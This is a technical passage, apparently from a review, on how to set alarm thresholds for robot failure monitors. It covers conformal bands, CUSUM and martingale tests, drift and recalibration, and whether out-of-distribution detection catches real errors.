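A time-varying band allows a high score where high scores are normal and sets a lower limit elsewhere. The statisticians Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed the method for whole curves, and three groups of roboticists have adapted it to anomaly scores: Xu and colleagues in FAIL-Detect, Römer and colleagues in FIPER and Rolland and colleagues in Robot-WATCHDOG. For a monitor that responds only to high scores, it works as follows:

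1. Engineers divide the successful runs into two groups, A and B.
2. They compute the mean score μ(t) of group A at each time t.
3. They use group A to choose a scale c(t), which sets how much variation to allow at each time.
4. For each run j in group B, they find the largest scaled rise above the mean: Dⱼ = maxₜ (sⱼ(t) − μ(t)) / c(t).
5. They set h to the k-th lowest of these values, where k is the conformal rank for the number of runs in group B.
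6. The threshold at time t is τ(t) = μ(t) + h × c(t).

A run exceeds the threshold at some time only if its largest scaled rise exceeds h, so the rank argument covers the whole run, as it did for the maxima. Group B must be separate because engineers have to fix μ and c before they measure the deviations in that group.

In the invented example below, each run has four stages, and the score normally rises during the grasp. The scale at each stage is the largest deviation seen in group A. The four runs make up group B.

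| | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Place | Highest score | Largest scaled rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ(t) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Scale c(t) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |
| Run 1 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Run 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Run 4 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

With four runs and α = 20%, k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so both methods use the highest of the four values. The constant threshold is 5.2 and the scaled band has h = 1.2. A third option leaves out the scale and adds the same margin everywhere. That margin is also 1.2, the largest unscaled rise, which occurs in run 3. Suppose the gripper closes on nothing, and the score stays too high afterwards.

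| | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Place | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing run | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | |
| Constant threshold | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | None |
| Band with equal margin | 2.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Place |
| Scaled band | 1.24 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.24 | Lift |

All three thresholds have the same 20% bound on false alarms, but the scaled band detects the failure first because it is tightest where successful runs differ least.

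This advantage depends on a good estimate of the scale. If the runs in group A happen to agree almost exactly at one moment, c(t) will be close to zero, and an ordinary run in group B can then have a very large scaled deviation, which raises h and widens the band everywhere else. In all their simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues used a scale based on the largest deviations, but in six of eight hardware calibrations they used an equal margin. In one of the towel tests, they computed the mean from only four runs and the width from 13.

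The published formulas also differ in how they measure deviation from the mean. Römer et al. and Rolland et al. use the absolute deviation, so an unusually low score can widen the band. The false-alarm bound still holds, but the threshold may be higher than necessary. Xu et al. subtract the score from the mean without taking the absolute value. Taken literally, their formula measures only how far scores fall below the mean, so it would not limit alarms from high scores.

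### Published levels that are only approximate

Splitting the runs leaves few for setting the width. At α = 5%, group B needs at least 19 runs, but Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 18 in five of their eight hardware calibrations. They describe h as the plain 95th percentile of the deviations, without the conformal correction. With 12 runs, even setting h to the highest deviation gives an average false-alarm rate of 1/13, or 7.7%. With 23 runs, the plain percentile is the 22nd-lowest deviation, which gives a rate of 2/24, or 8.3%. The conformal correction would use the 23rd, which gives 1/24, or 4.2%.

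The choice of α also matters less when groups are small. When Xu and colleagues varied α from 1% to 10%, the hardware results changed less than the simulated ones, partly because several values of α led to the same calibration value.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that Robot-WATCHDOG uses an uncorrected quantile. They describe its level as approximate and warn that the difference is not negligible with a few tens of demonstrations. They also report that α = 0.05 flagged 0.2% to 3% of nominal steps, while α = 0.99 flagged 10% to 15%, and conclude that the stated level doesn't match the results. However, α limits the share of runs with any alarm, not the share of flagged steps. A monitor could raise an alarm in 99% of runs but flag only 10% of steps if most runs had a few brief alarms.

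The difference matters for their main results after calibration, which average over α from 0.80 to 0.95. These settings allow roughly 80% to 95% of successful runs to raise an alarm at some point. That may be acceptable when a person reviews flagged moments in a recording, but a robot that stops at the first alarm would rarely finish a task. Their simpler score, which compares object paths, worked best at stricter settings, with α between 0.05 and 0.15.

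### When runs differ in length or speed

A band relies on each time step falling in the same stage of the task in every run. Suppose the robot in the example pauses before reaching for the object, so its scores are 1.0, 1.0, 4.0 and 2.0. The grasp is normal, but the monitor compares its score of 4.0 with the limit for lifting, which is lower than the limit for grasping. Both bands raise a false alarm, while the constant threshold of 5.2 does not. In FIPER, Römer and colleagues also found that time-varying thresholds gave more false alarms than a constant one when the policy did subtasks in a different order or with uneven timing.

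If the calibration runs include similar pauses, the guarantee still holds, but the band becomes wider because at any given time some runs are grasping and others are not, which makes deviations from the mean large. With enough variation in timing, the band may be no more sensitive than a constant threshold.

Runs also differ in length, and the mean has no value beyond the end of the longest calibration run. Robot-WATCHDOG keeps the last value of the band from then on, a practical choice that the conformal argument doesn't cover. This affects many failures, because a robot that can't finish its task often continues until the time limit. A constant threshold doesn't need to be extended, but a longer run has more chances to exceed it. The guarantee for a constant threshold therefore also assumes that new successful runs have the same mix of lengths as the calibration runs.

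Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, instead match each image to a stage of the task. Their monitor, FIDeL, divides images into patches and stores the mean and standard deviation of the patches' features at each time step of the nominal demonstrations. At runtime, it works in three steps:

1. It compares the new image with every stored time step. The cost of a match is the least total change needed to turn one set of patch features into the other.
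2. It selects the time step with the lowest cost.
3. It compares the score of each patch with the limit for that patch at the selected time step, and flags the image if more than a chosen percentage of patches exceed their limits.

In the example, the late grasp would match the stored grasp, so the monitor would use the correct limit of 5.2. But matching images discards information about time, so a robot that stops just before a grasp could keep matching the same nominal moment and get a low score every time. FIDeL's memory and calibration also share a few dozen demonstrations at most. With 40 demonstrations and equal splits, only ten would remain for setting the width, which is too few for a 5% guarantee.

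### Gathering evidence over several steps

A slightly raised score that lasts for several steps may be more informative than one high score. Suppose a score is normally 1, with an occasional one-step spike to 4, and a failure raises it to 2 and keeps it there. A single-step threshold must be at least 4 to avoid false alarms from the spikes, so it never detects the failure.

A moving-window sum like FIPER's can separate a spike from a failure. With a window of five steps, the normal sum is 5, and a spike raises it to 8. A failure adds 1 to the sum at each step, so the sum reaches 9 at the fourth step and passes a threshold of 8. With a window of two steps, a spike raises the sum to 5 and a failure raises it to at most 4, so any threshold that catches the failure also flags the spike. To keep the run-level guarantee, engineers calibrate on the highest window sum in each successful run instead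 of the highest single score.

Römer and colleagues tested windows of 1 to 50 planning steps. Longer windows generally improved accuracy but delayed alarms, and the best length varied with the score and the type of threshold. They chose windows of 25 and 50 steps for FIPER's two scores. In three of the five tasks, the average run lasted 47 steps or fewer, so the 50-step window usually covered the whole run so far. This made it effectively a running total, which they criticise STAC for using.

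The delay a running total adds to an alarm depends on its threshold. Suppose a nominal run has 100 steps with a score of 1 each, and the total has a constant threshold of 105. If a failure at step 20 raises the score to 2, the total passes 105 at step 63. A robot that is working normally but needs more than 105 steps triggers a false alarm at step 106. A time-varying threshold of t + 5, where t is the current step, detects the same failure at step 26, and the slow robot stays below it. This explains why STAC's alarms came much earlier when Xu and colleagues gave it a time-varying band.

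A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, avoids growth with time by subtracting an allowance b at each step and never letting the total fall below zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + s(t) − b)

With b = 1.5, normal steps keep C at zero. A spike to 4 raises C to 2.5, and it returns to zero in five steps. A failure with a score of 2 adds 0.5 per step, so C passes a threshold of 2.5 at the sixth step. Unlike a window, CUSUM has no fixed length, so it can also detect a weaker change that takes longer to build up. But it never detects a change that leaves the average score below b.

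### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale gathers evidence from p-values instead of raw scores. It starts at M(0) = 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by a factor that is large when p is small:

M(t) = M(t − 1) × ε × p(t)^(ε − 1)

Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.5 multiplies M by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 2.24. If nominal p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1. The chance that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. If M starts at 1, one p-value of 0.05 doesn't trigger the alarm, but four in a row do because they raise M to 25.

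This bound holds for a run of any length, which suits a patrolling drone whose task has no set end. However, long periods of normal operation can delay an alarm. With ε = 0.5, M typically shrinks by about 18% per nominal step, so after 100 steps it is around four billionths. It then takes 28 p-values of 0.05 in a row to reach 20, compared with four at the start of the run.

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos applied conformal martingales to cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as cars with automatic emergency braking. They combined the martingale with a CUSUM test so that earlier normal data would not hide new evidence of an anomaly. This kind of test needs its own threshold, because Ville's inequality no longer justifies an alarm level of 20.

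Correlation is a more serious problem for robots. If a harmless but unusual shadow stays in view for ten frames, the monitor gets ten low p-values and multiplies them as if each were new evidence. Comparing every frame with the same calibration set also makes the p-values dependent, so an unlucky set can push M upwards throughout a run. Engineers can avoid assuming independence by treating M as an ordinary score, computing its highest value in each successful run and setting the alarm level from those maxima. The bound then applies only to runs like the calibration runs, and it no longer holds for runs of any length.

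### The trade between delay and false alarms

Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold for FIPER on the same five tasks. An alarm required both scores to be high at once. The last column gives the average alarm time in failed runs that the monitor detected, as a share of the time limit.

| Threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failures missed | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from run maxima | 13% | 41% | 45% |
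| Band over the whole run | 16% | 28% | 47% |
| Separate threshold at each step | 35% | 9% | 30% |

The constant threshold and the band both flagged a larger share of successful runs than their targets of 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to test conditions that differed from those in calibration. The band missed fewer failures than the constant threshold but did not raise alarms earlier on average. However, the two averages cover different sets of failures, because each includes only the failures that the monitor detected.

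The step-by-step threshold has no guarantee for the whole run, but it missed the fewest failures and gave the earliest alarms. Römer and colleagues also use a measure of accuracy that gives less credit for later alarms, on which the step-by-step threshold scored 0.65, the band 0.62 and the constant threshold 0.61. Although the scores were close, the step-by-step threshold more than doubled the share of successful runs with a false alarm. It might suit a robot assisting a surgeon, where a late warning could be dangerous. In a warehouse, where a dropped parcel is a smaller problem than frequent stops, the band or the constant threshold would probably be better.

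## When do thresholds set on nominal data fail?

As FIPER's results showed, a conformal threshold can give too many false alarms when conditions differ from those in calibration, because new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores. False alarms increase if a change raises the scores of normal runs, and misses increase if a change lowers the scores of failing runs or causes failures that don't affect the score.

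### Correlated frames

Suppose a team records ten flights of 500 frames each and treats the 5,000 frames as independent. In the extreme case, the score is constant within each flight and differs only between flights. With α = 5%, the conformal rank falls among the frames of the highest-scoring flight, so τ equals that flight's score. An eleventh flight scores higher with probability 1/11, so the average false-alarm rate is 9.1% instead of 5%. The realised rate also varies more from one set of ten flights to another, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for sets of 5,000 independent frames. The mistake adds false alarms on average, but if one of the ten flights had an unusually high score, τ will be too high and the monitor will miss more anomalies.

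Ward and colleagues avoid this mistake by smoothing each run's scores and keeping only the highest. The runs must still be exchangeable, and the team had only 14 nominal runs to set and test thresholds for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They split these runs in half at random, set a threshold from one half and tested it on the other. They repeated this 32 times and averaged the thresholds, a procedure called a delete-d jackknife.

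Averaging makes the threshold depend less on any one split, but it doesn't add any runs. The usual proof also doesn't cover the averaged threshold, because an average of 32 thresholds has no fixed rank among the calibration scores. The target was to accept 85% of nominal runs. With the world model's uncertainty score, the thresholds accepted 88% on average, but the figure varied by about 17 percentage points between splits. With a score based on the smoothness of movement, they accepted only 65%. Ward and colleagues suspect that a set this small often splits into halves that differ. Random splits also don't test how a threshold will perform on later runs, because both halves come from the same recordings.

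### Wear, drift and policy updates

Ward and colleagues warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can all invalidate the guarantee. If a camera slips or its colours fade, normal images look less like the stored ones, and false alarms increase. Wear can also increase misses. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) simulated worn gripper fingers by reducing their friction, a change that isn't visible in the camera image. A score based only on the scene's appearance could stay low while the robot dropped more objects.

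A policy update changes how the robot moves, and therefore its scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in groups of robots that update their safety margins. The new margins change the control policies, which can shift the scores and void the guarantee. The type of error depends on the score. If the new policy moves more smoothly, even its failing runs may have action-consistency scores too low to cross the old threshold. If the monitor uses the policy's own embeddings, retraining can move normal observations far from the stored ones and cause false alarms.

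Jadhav and colleagues used 434 recorded runs of four VLA models on real robot arms to test a failure monitor. They trained the monitor on one task, then switched to another task or another version of the policy without updating it. Its AUROC among runs of the same task fell from 0.62 before the switch to 0.536 after it. At a level this close to chance, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of failures will flag nearly 80% of successes. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because it only trades missed failures for false alarms and doesn't change how the monitor ranks the runs.

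The monitor was weak even before the switch, probably because the researchers trained it on only ten runs. Each task also had its own finetuned policy, so the results don't separate the effect of a new task from that of new network weights.

### New sites

Scores usually rise at a new site even when the robot is working, as they did on unfamiliar roads in CARLA, where CLIP's false-alarm rate jumped. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with FAIL-Detect on real robot arms. They calibrated one set of bands only in the original setting and applied it to the altered ones, such as the crumpled towel. Accuracy fell with most scores, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every run, including almost all the successful ones.

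Xu and colleagues also calibrated separate bands from successful runs in each setting, and these did better. In simulation, the bands from the original setting still worked after the camera bump. They suggest that the real policies were more sensitive to the changes. Even when the arms succeeded in a new setting, they were often slow or jerky, and their scores were higher. The researchers add that such runs should perhaps count as failures. That might be reasonable for a robot working near people, but it changes what the monitor is meant to detect.

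Separate bands require 17 to 20 successful runs in each new setting. The towel-folding policy succeeded in 58% of its runs in its new setting, so collecting 17 successes would take about 29 attempts, 12 of them failures. A person has to judge every attempt, and the robot has no reliable monitor in the meantime. The separate bands may also miss more failures, because their normal range includes slow and jerky movement. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since Xu and colleagues tested the separate bands on 20 runs per setting and the original bands on 50.

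Some thresholds do transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover tasks missing from the calibration data. But they found that successful runs had similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so the thresholds appeared to work on both. Training on labelled failures and taking all the tasks from one benchmark probably helped.

### Thresholds tuned on the test data

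In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got poor results with a threshold for one of two robot policies that grasp objects, so they adjusted it until the results improved. They used a nearest-neighbour cosine score and wanted to use the share of alarms to forecast how often each policy would fail. They therefore set the threshold to flag at most 35% of nominal observations, matching the policies' failure rate of about 35%.

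For one policy, this threshold flagged most observations in the altered scenes. The researchers called it too conservative, meaning that it raised too many alarms. (Römer and colleagues used the same word for a threshold that was too high.) They had calibrated it on only 70 nominal observations, and each embedding had 264,195 numbers (515 × 513). They corrected the threshold by hand, calculating it as if the policy succeeded 80% of the time instead of 65%. In the conformal formula, this moves τ from the 47th-lowest calibration score to the 57th.

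Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the small sample and the very large embedding made the threshold sensitive. The sample size can't be the whole explanation, because with 70 independent observations the realised false-alarm rate on nominal data would average 34%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The size of the embedding doesn't affect the conformal guarantee, but it can affect the score, because small changes in many of the embedding's numbers can add up to a large distance. The altered scenes may have raised the scores in this way without making the task much harder.

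The correction reduced false alarms, but a higher threshold can also miss more real problems. The researchers chose the correction after seeing how many observations from the altered scenes the original threshold flagged, then tested their forecasts on the same observations. The forecasts for that policy may therefore be less accurate in new conditions.

Choosing a quantile from test results causes the same problem. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a four-legged robot that reads industrial gauges. It uses one world model trained on successful readings and another trained on known failures, and reports an anomaly when a video's scores exceed the thresholds for both. Like Ward and colleagues, they keep one maximum score per run. They acknowledge they can't assume exchangeability, so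 they choose a quantile without claiming a guarantee.

Ho and colleagues compared three quantiles as thresholds on the test videos. With their preferred score, the error in predicting the next compressed image, the detector recognised 91% of anomalies at the 90th percentile, 77% at the 95th and none at the 100th. They recommend the 90th, but its 91% is the best of three results on those videos, and the detector could miss more anomalies or raise more false alarms on new ones. All the videos came from two sites within one month, so they are little evidence of how well the thresholds would work in another season.

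Ho and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis distance tended to overfit the calibration data in the same tests. Their table shows it recognising exactly 90% of successful and failed readings at the 90th percentile and 95% at the 95th. Neither percentage is possible with 45 successful or 37 failed test videos. A threshold set at either percentile accepts almost exactly that share of its own calibration data, so the figures may come from the calibration data.

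### Recalibration and weighting

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate regularly, for example on the last 50 successful runs. Until the robot has completed 50 successful runs at a new site, the calibration set still includes runs from earlier sites, and false alarms may stay high. Using fewer runs lets the threshold adapt faster but makes it depend more on chance.

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration data instead of collecting more. They weight each calibration score by how common its conditions will be, divided by how common they were in calibration. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of these scores, with some weight reserved for the new observation.

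Suppose a team calibrates a drone's detector on 80 day flights and 20 night flights, and every night score is higher than every day score. The drone will now fly at night half the time, so night scores get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and day scores get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Four night scores exceed the ordinary 5% threshold, which would give false alarms on about 12% of flights in the new mix. Only one night score exceeds the weighted threshold, which would reduce the false alarm rate to about 4.8%.

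Weighting works only if the team knows the new mix of conditions and already has data from each one. A team that has never flown at night has no night scores to weight. The distribution of scores within each condition must also stay the same, so weighting won't correct for a scratched lens.

### Adapting to the outcome of each run

An adaptive conformal threshold changes a little after each result, so engineers don't have to predict how conditions will change. Jadhav and colleagues update theirs only after successful runs, since an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds:

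new τ = τ + η × (1 − α) if the successful run had an alarm

new τ = τ − η × α if it had none

With α = 10% and a step size η of 0.05, a false alarm raises τ by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The changes cancel out when one successful run in ten has a false alarm.

Updating the threshold after every run would limit the overall alarm rate instead of the false-alarm rate. If the robot fails in 30% of its runs and the threshold keeps alarms to 10% of all runs, the monitor will miss at least two-thirds of the failures.

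If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average false-alarm rate over N successful runs is guaranteed to stay within (1 + η)/(ηN) of the target, whatever changes occur. For η = 0.05 this margin is 21/N, which is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, too loose to be useful. The bound applies to the average over all conditions so far, so periods with few false alarms elsewhere can offset many at a new site. It also doesn't limit missed detections. In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed near its target except when the lighting and the objects changed together.

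The method requires the outcome of every run, but if an alarm stops the robot, no one finds out whether the run would have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying recorded runs, which an alarm couldn't interrupt. With a working robot, either a person would have to judge the stopped runs, or some runs would have to continue despite the alarm when that is safe.

A new threshold can't correct the order of the scores, so Jadhav and colleagues also refit the last layer of the monitor's network after each run, using the run's success or failure as the label. On the real robot runs, this raised the AUROC after a switch from 0.536 to 0.656, a clear improvement, but the monitor would still confuse many failures with successes. In simulation, the refitted monitor did better than the frozen one on four of five sets of tests. But on one set, an ordinary Mahalanobis distance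 that used no failure labels did better than both, scoring 0.805 against the refitted monitor's 0.748.

### When the threshold absorbs the fault

Many adaptive thresholds rise after every alarm and fall after every quiet step, without using outcomes, which keeps the overall alarm rate at α. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates how much evidence of a fault the alarms then provide. If a fault suddenly raises every score by δ and then persists, the total number of extra alarms is within one of δ/η, no matter how long the fault lasts. After those alarms, the threshold has also risen by about δ, and the alarm rate returns to α.

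If a fault raises the scores by c per step, the long-run alarm rate is α + c/η, as long as c is less than η(1 − α). The rate depends on how fast the scores rise, not on how far they have already risen. The table shows both results for α = 5%.

| Step size η | Extra alarms after a sudden rise of 1 | Alarm rate during a rise of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100 | 15% |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 6% |
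| 0.5 | about 2 | 5.2% |

With η = 0.5, the scores could rise by 10 over 10,000 steps while the alarm rate stayed almost on target. A smaller step size makes the fault easier to notice but the monitor slower to adapt to a harmless change. If a new site raises every score by 1, a monitor with η = 0.01 gives about 100 extra false alarms before it settles. The rule receives only the score, so it responds the same way to a new carpet and a failing sensor.

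A more sophisticated rule can't remove this limit. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-alarm rate at 5% during any harmless drift of up to 0.001 per step. A fault that raises the score at that speed produces the same scores as a harmless drift, so no rule based on the scores can detect it more than 5% of the time. Atarmla shows that the limit extends to faults up to twice as fast, but this is a worst case. A fault of 0.002 per step stays hidden only if a harmless drift is lowering the score by 0.001 per step at the same time.

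Engineers can reduce the risk by recording the threshold as well as the alarms. In the example with η = 0.5, the alarm rate barely changes, but τ rises by about 10, and a person can investigate that rise. Updating the threshold only after successful runs also helps, because a fault that makes every run fail then can't raise it. But a gripper that is wearing out may succeed hundreds of times before it drops anything, and the threshold could adapt to the wear during those runs.

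### Setting the threshold with examples of possible threats

Engineers could include examples of possible problems when they set the threshold, instead of adapting after deployment. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether this helps against problems that aren't among the examples. They tested 24 monitors, each designed to reject wrong answers from an image classifier, on nine problems, including unfamiliar types of image, blur, changes in brightness and images deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

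For each threat, the researchers chose thresholds using four sets of data: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images combined with examples of the target threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. They then tested every threshold on new ordinary images and the target threat.

Examples of the target threat helped most, but they are unavailable for a threat that no one has foreseen. Examples of the other eight threats gave no reliable benefit. These examples made results worse when Dang and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise g-mean, but better when they chose it to maximise F1 after balancing the number of right and wrong answers. G-mean is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. When the researchers compared the better method for each set, ordinary images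 alone did better on g-mean, and there was no significant difference on F1.

Adding the other eight threats also made results worse when the target threat was already included. For one monitor, Dang and colleagues found that the varied threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the best threshold for the mixture worked poorly for the target threat. They suggest that examples from a narrower group of related threats might work better, but they didn't test this.

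The study used small images and no robots, and its statistical tests compare rankings, so they don't show how large the differences would be in practice. The classifiers also got between 7% and 27% of the ordinary images wrong, and the researchers used these mistakes to choose the thresholds. A robotics team with only successful runs can't do this. If a safety analysis identifies a specific hazard, such as dust on the lens at a cement works, recordings of it should help to set the threshold. A varied collection of unrelated hazards probably won't help the monitor detect one that no one expected.

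## Does detecting unusual inputs catch the errors that matter?

A monitor with a well-chosen threshold flags few ordinary inputs and, ideally, many unusual ones. This makes a robot safer only if the unusual inputs are also the ones it gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the two groups of inputs differ enough to mislead researchers, and that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

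### Right on unusual inputs, wrong on familiar ones

Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x:

model scope = {x : f(x) is the correct output for x}

A perfect monitor accepts every input that the network handles correctly and rejects all others, which are called out-of-model-scope. Retraining the network therefore changes which inputs the monitor should reject. Which inputs count as unusual, however, depends only on the training data. A detector of unusual inputs raises needless alarms on those that the network handles correctly, and it misses the network's mistakes on familiar inputs.

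It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as unusual. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after slight brightening, 55.2% after more and 37.9% at the strongest level. If a researcher counts the slightly brightened images as OOD, a monitor gets a perfect score on them by rejecting them all, even though the network classifies about four of them correctly for every one it gets wrong. It is much clearer whether an answer is wrong, as long as someone has labelled the image.

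To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector. They knew which set each image came from, so they could reject every image from the unusual sets and no others. They paired each of three collections of ordinary images with nine unusual sets: three showed new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or resolution, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 tests.

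On new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the networks' errors in the median test. When the unusual images were altered or attacked, it caught a smaller share and rejected many correct answers.

Even 93% would be optimistic for most robots, because unusual inputs are far more common in such tests than in service. Let q be the share of inputs that are unusual, u the error rate on those, and v the error rate on ordinary inputs. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of all errors:

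share of errors caught = qu / (qu + (1 − q)v)

When the unusual inputs are new kinds of object, u is 100% because the network has no correct category to choose. If v is 6.3%, as it was for the original photographs above, the detector catches 94% of errors when half of the inputs are unusual. When only one in 100 is unusual, it catches 14% of errors, and the other 86% are mistakes on ordinary images.

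Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the rankings depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or to detect unusual images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box that contains the network's features for each category of training image, and rejects any input whose features fall outside. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting unusual images. The researchers gave each of the other five monitors the threshold that worked best on the test data, so the rankings might differ with thresholds set from nominal data.

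Thinking in terms of errors also suggests building the boxes without the training images that the network gets wrong. A network usually has some of these, 127 out of 50,000 in one case here. They often have odd features, so including them as examples of safe inputs makes the boxes much larger. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work, and it raised the average share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

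### Why unusualness is still a usable proxy

A good reply to this argument is that engineers need the correct answers to count errors, and they can't label inputs they haven't foreseen. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accept the distinction but call the model scope "purely theoretical", because specifying it would require the correct answer for every possible input. Rolland and colleagues make a similar point about the defective parts and unexpected human actions that a robot arm may encounter.

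The reply is compatible with the original argument, because the reply concerns how to build a monitor and the original argument concerns how to test one. Guérin and colleagues also build their monitors from ordinary training data, without examples of unsafe inputs. They recommend testing on inputs with known answers, including unusual ones, which is practical for an image classifier with a labelled test set. But a monitor that catches the errors in such a test may still miss unforeseen ones, as the experiments of Dang and colleagues with varied threats suggested. For unforeseen inputs, engineers have to use unusualness as a proxy for error, so it matters how closely the two are correlated.

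### Forecasting success from the share of alarms

Majumdar and colleagues tested the proxy on robot arms that grasp objects. Their system, RoboART, forecasts how well a policy will work in new conditions before anyone tries it there. It works in three steps:

1. An image-editing model changes one condition in pictures from the start of normal runs, for example by adding a person beside the table or turning the light blue. A vision-language model picks the best of four edits and discards the picture if none is accurate.
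2. The monitor scores about 100 edited pictures by their distance from nominal ones in the policy's own embedding space.
3. The forecast success rate is one minus the share of pictures that the monitor flags.

The researchers then created 12 such conditions on the real robot and ran two policies at least 20 times each in every condition. One was a hybrid that combined a learned policy with a motion planner, and the other was a plain diffusion policy. The table compares the forecasts with the measured success rates. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecasts put the 12 conditions in the right order, and 0 means no relation. The last two rows use camera images from the real runs instead of edited ones.

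| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |

The forecasts put the conditions in largely the right order, which was not always obvious. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The forecasts correctly ranked the table height as the greater problem.

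The predicted success rates were less accurate. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 19 points as roughly what chance would produce with so few runs. But with 20 runs and 100 images per condition, chance would produce an average error of about 10 points at most. That could explain all of the hybrid policy's error but only about half of the plain policy's. Predictions from real images were no better overall, perhaps because each condition had only about 20 images.

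A monitor can correctly forecast the failure rate for a condition without flagging the runs that fail. Suppose a policy fails in 35 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 35. The forecast rate is correct, but if the alarms are unrelated to the failures, the monitor will catch only about 12 failures and miss about 23. These results support using anomaly scores to decide where to deploy a robot or what data to collect, but they are weaker evidence for using the same scores to stop individual runs.

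The researchers used their forecasts to choose the three conditions where the hybrid policy was expected to do worst, recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each, and trained the policy further on them. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. They also rose two- to fivefold in other lighting and against other backgrounds, so an hour of data from different conditions might have helped nearly as much.

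A visual score also can't predict failures whose causes don't show up on camera. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

One way to bring alarms closer to real failures is to check what the anomaly is. Rolland and colleagues added such a check, which they call semantic filtering, to FIDeL, their monitor that matches each image to a stage of the task. When FIDeL detects an anomaly, it sends four things to a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters: a description of the task, the current image, a normal image from the matching stage, and a heatmap that marks the most unusual areas. The model then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. (AESOP's larger language model makes a similar judgement.)

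The team tested FIDeL on recordings of ten household and industrial tasks, and on a soldering task that a learned policy performed by itself. Harmless anomalies included loose screws on the work surface and a person walking in the background. Failures included dropping the soldering iron and spilling a cup.

Without the filter, FIDeL's results fell sharply once harmless anomalies no longer counted as correct detections. On the soldering task, the share of failure-free observations that it left unflagged dropped by 23%. With the filter, the monitor caught 85.8% of the observations that showed failures but also flagged 25.2% of those that didn't, which would be too many for a robot that stops at the first alarm.

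The filter raises an alarm only if an input is anomalous and the vision-language model judges that the anomaly matters, so it can remove alarms but can't add them. It therefore corrects only one of the two mismatches that Guérin and colleagues describe. If the robot makes a mistake in a scene that looks normal, the vision-language model never receives the image. For example, a robot might press the right buttons in the wrong order while every frame resembles some moment of a correct demonstration. The filter can also cancel correct alarms, and Rolland and colleagues report that it introduced a small number of misses.

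### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Counting errors instead of unusual inputs is still not the same as measuring safety. In Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, much of the same team defines three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. They use two kinds of return, which are totals of future rewards until the end of a run. The safety return S is higher when the robot avoids hazards, and the mission return M is higher when it makes progress with its task. Averaged over the inputs that the robot will meet:

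Safety Gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

Residual Hazard = S(perfect component) − S(with monitor)

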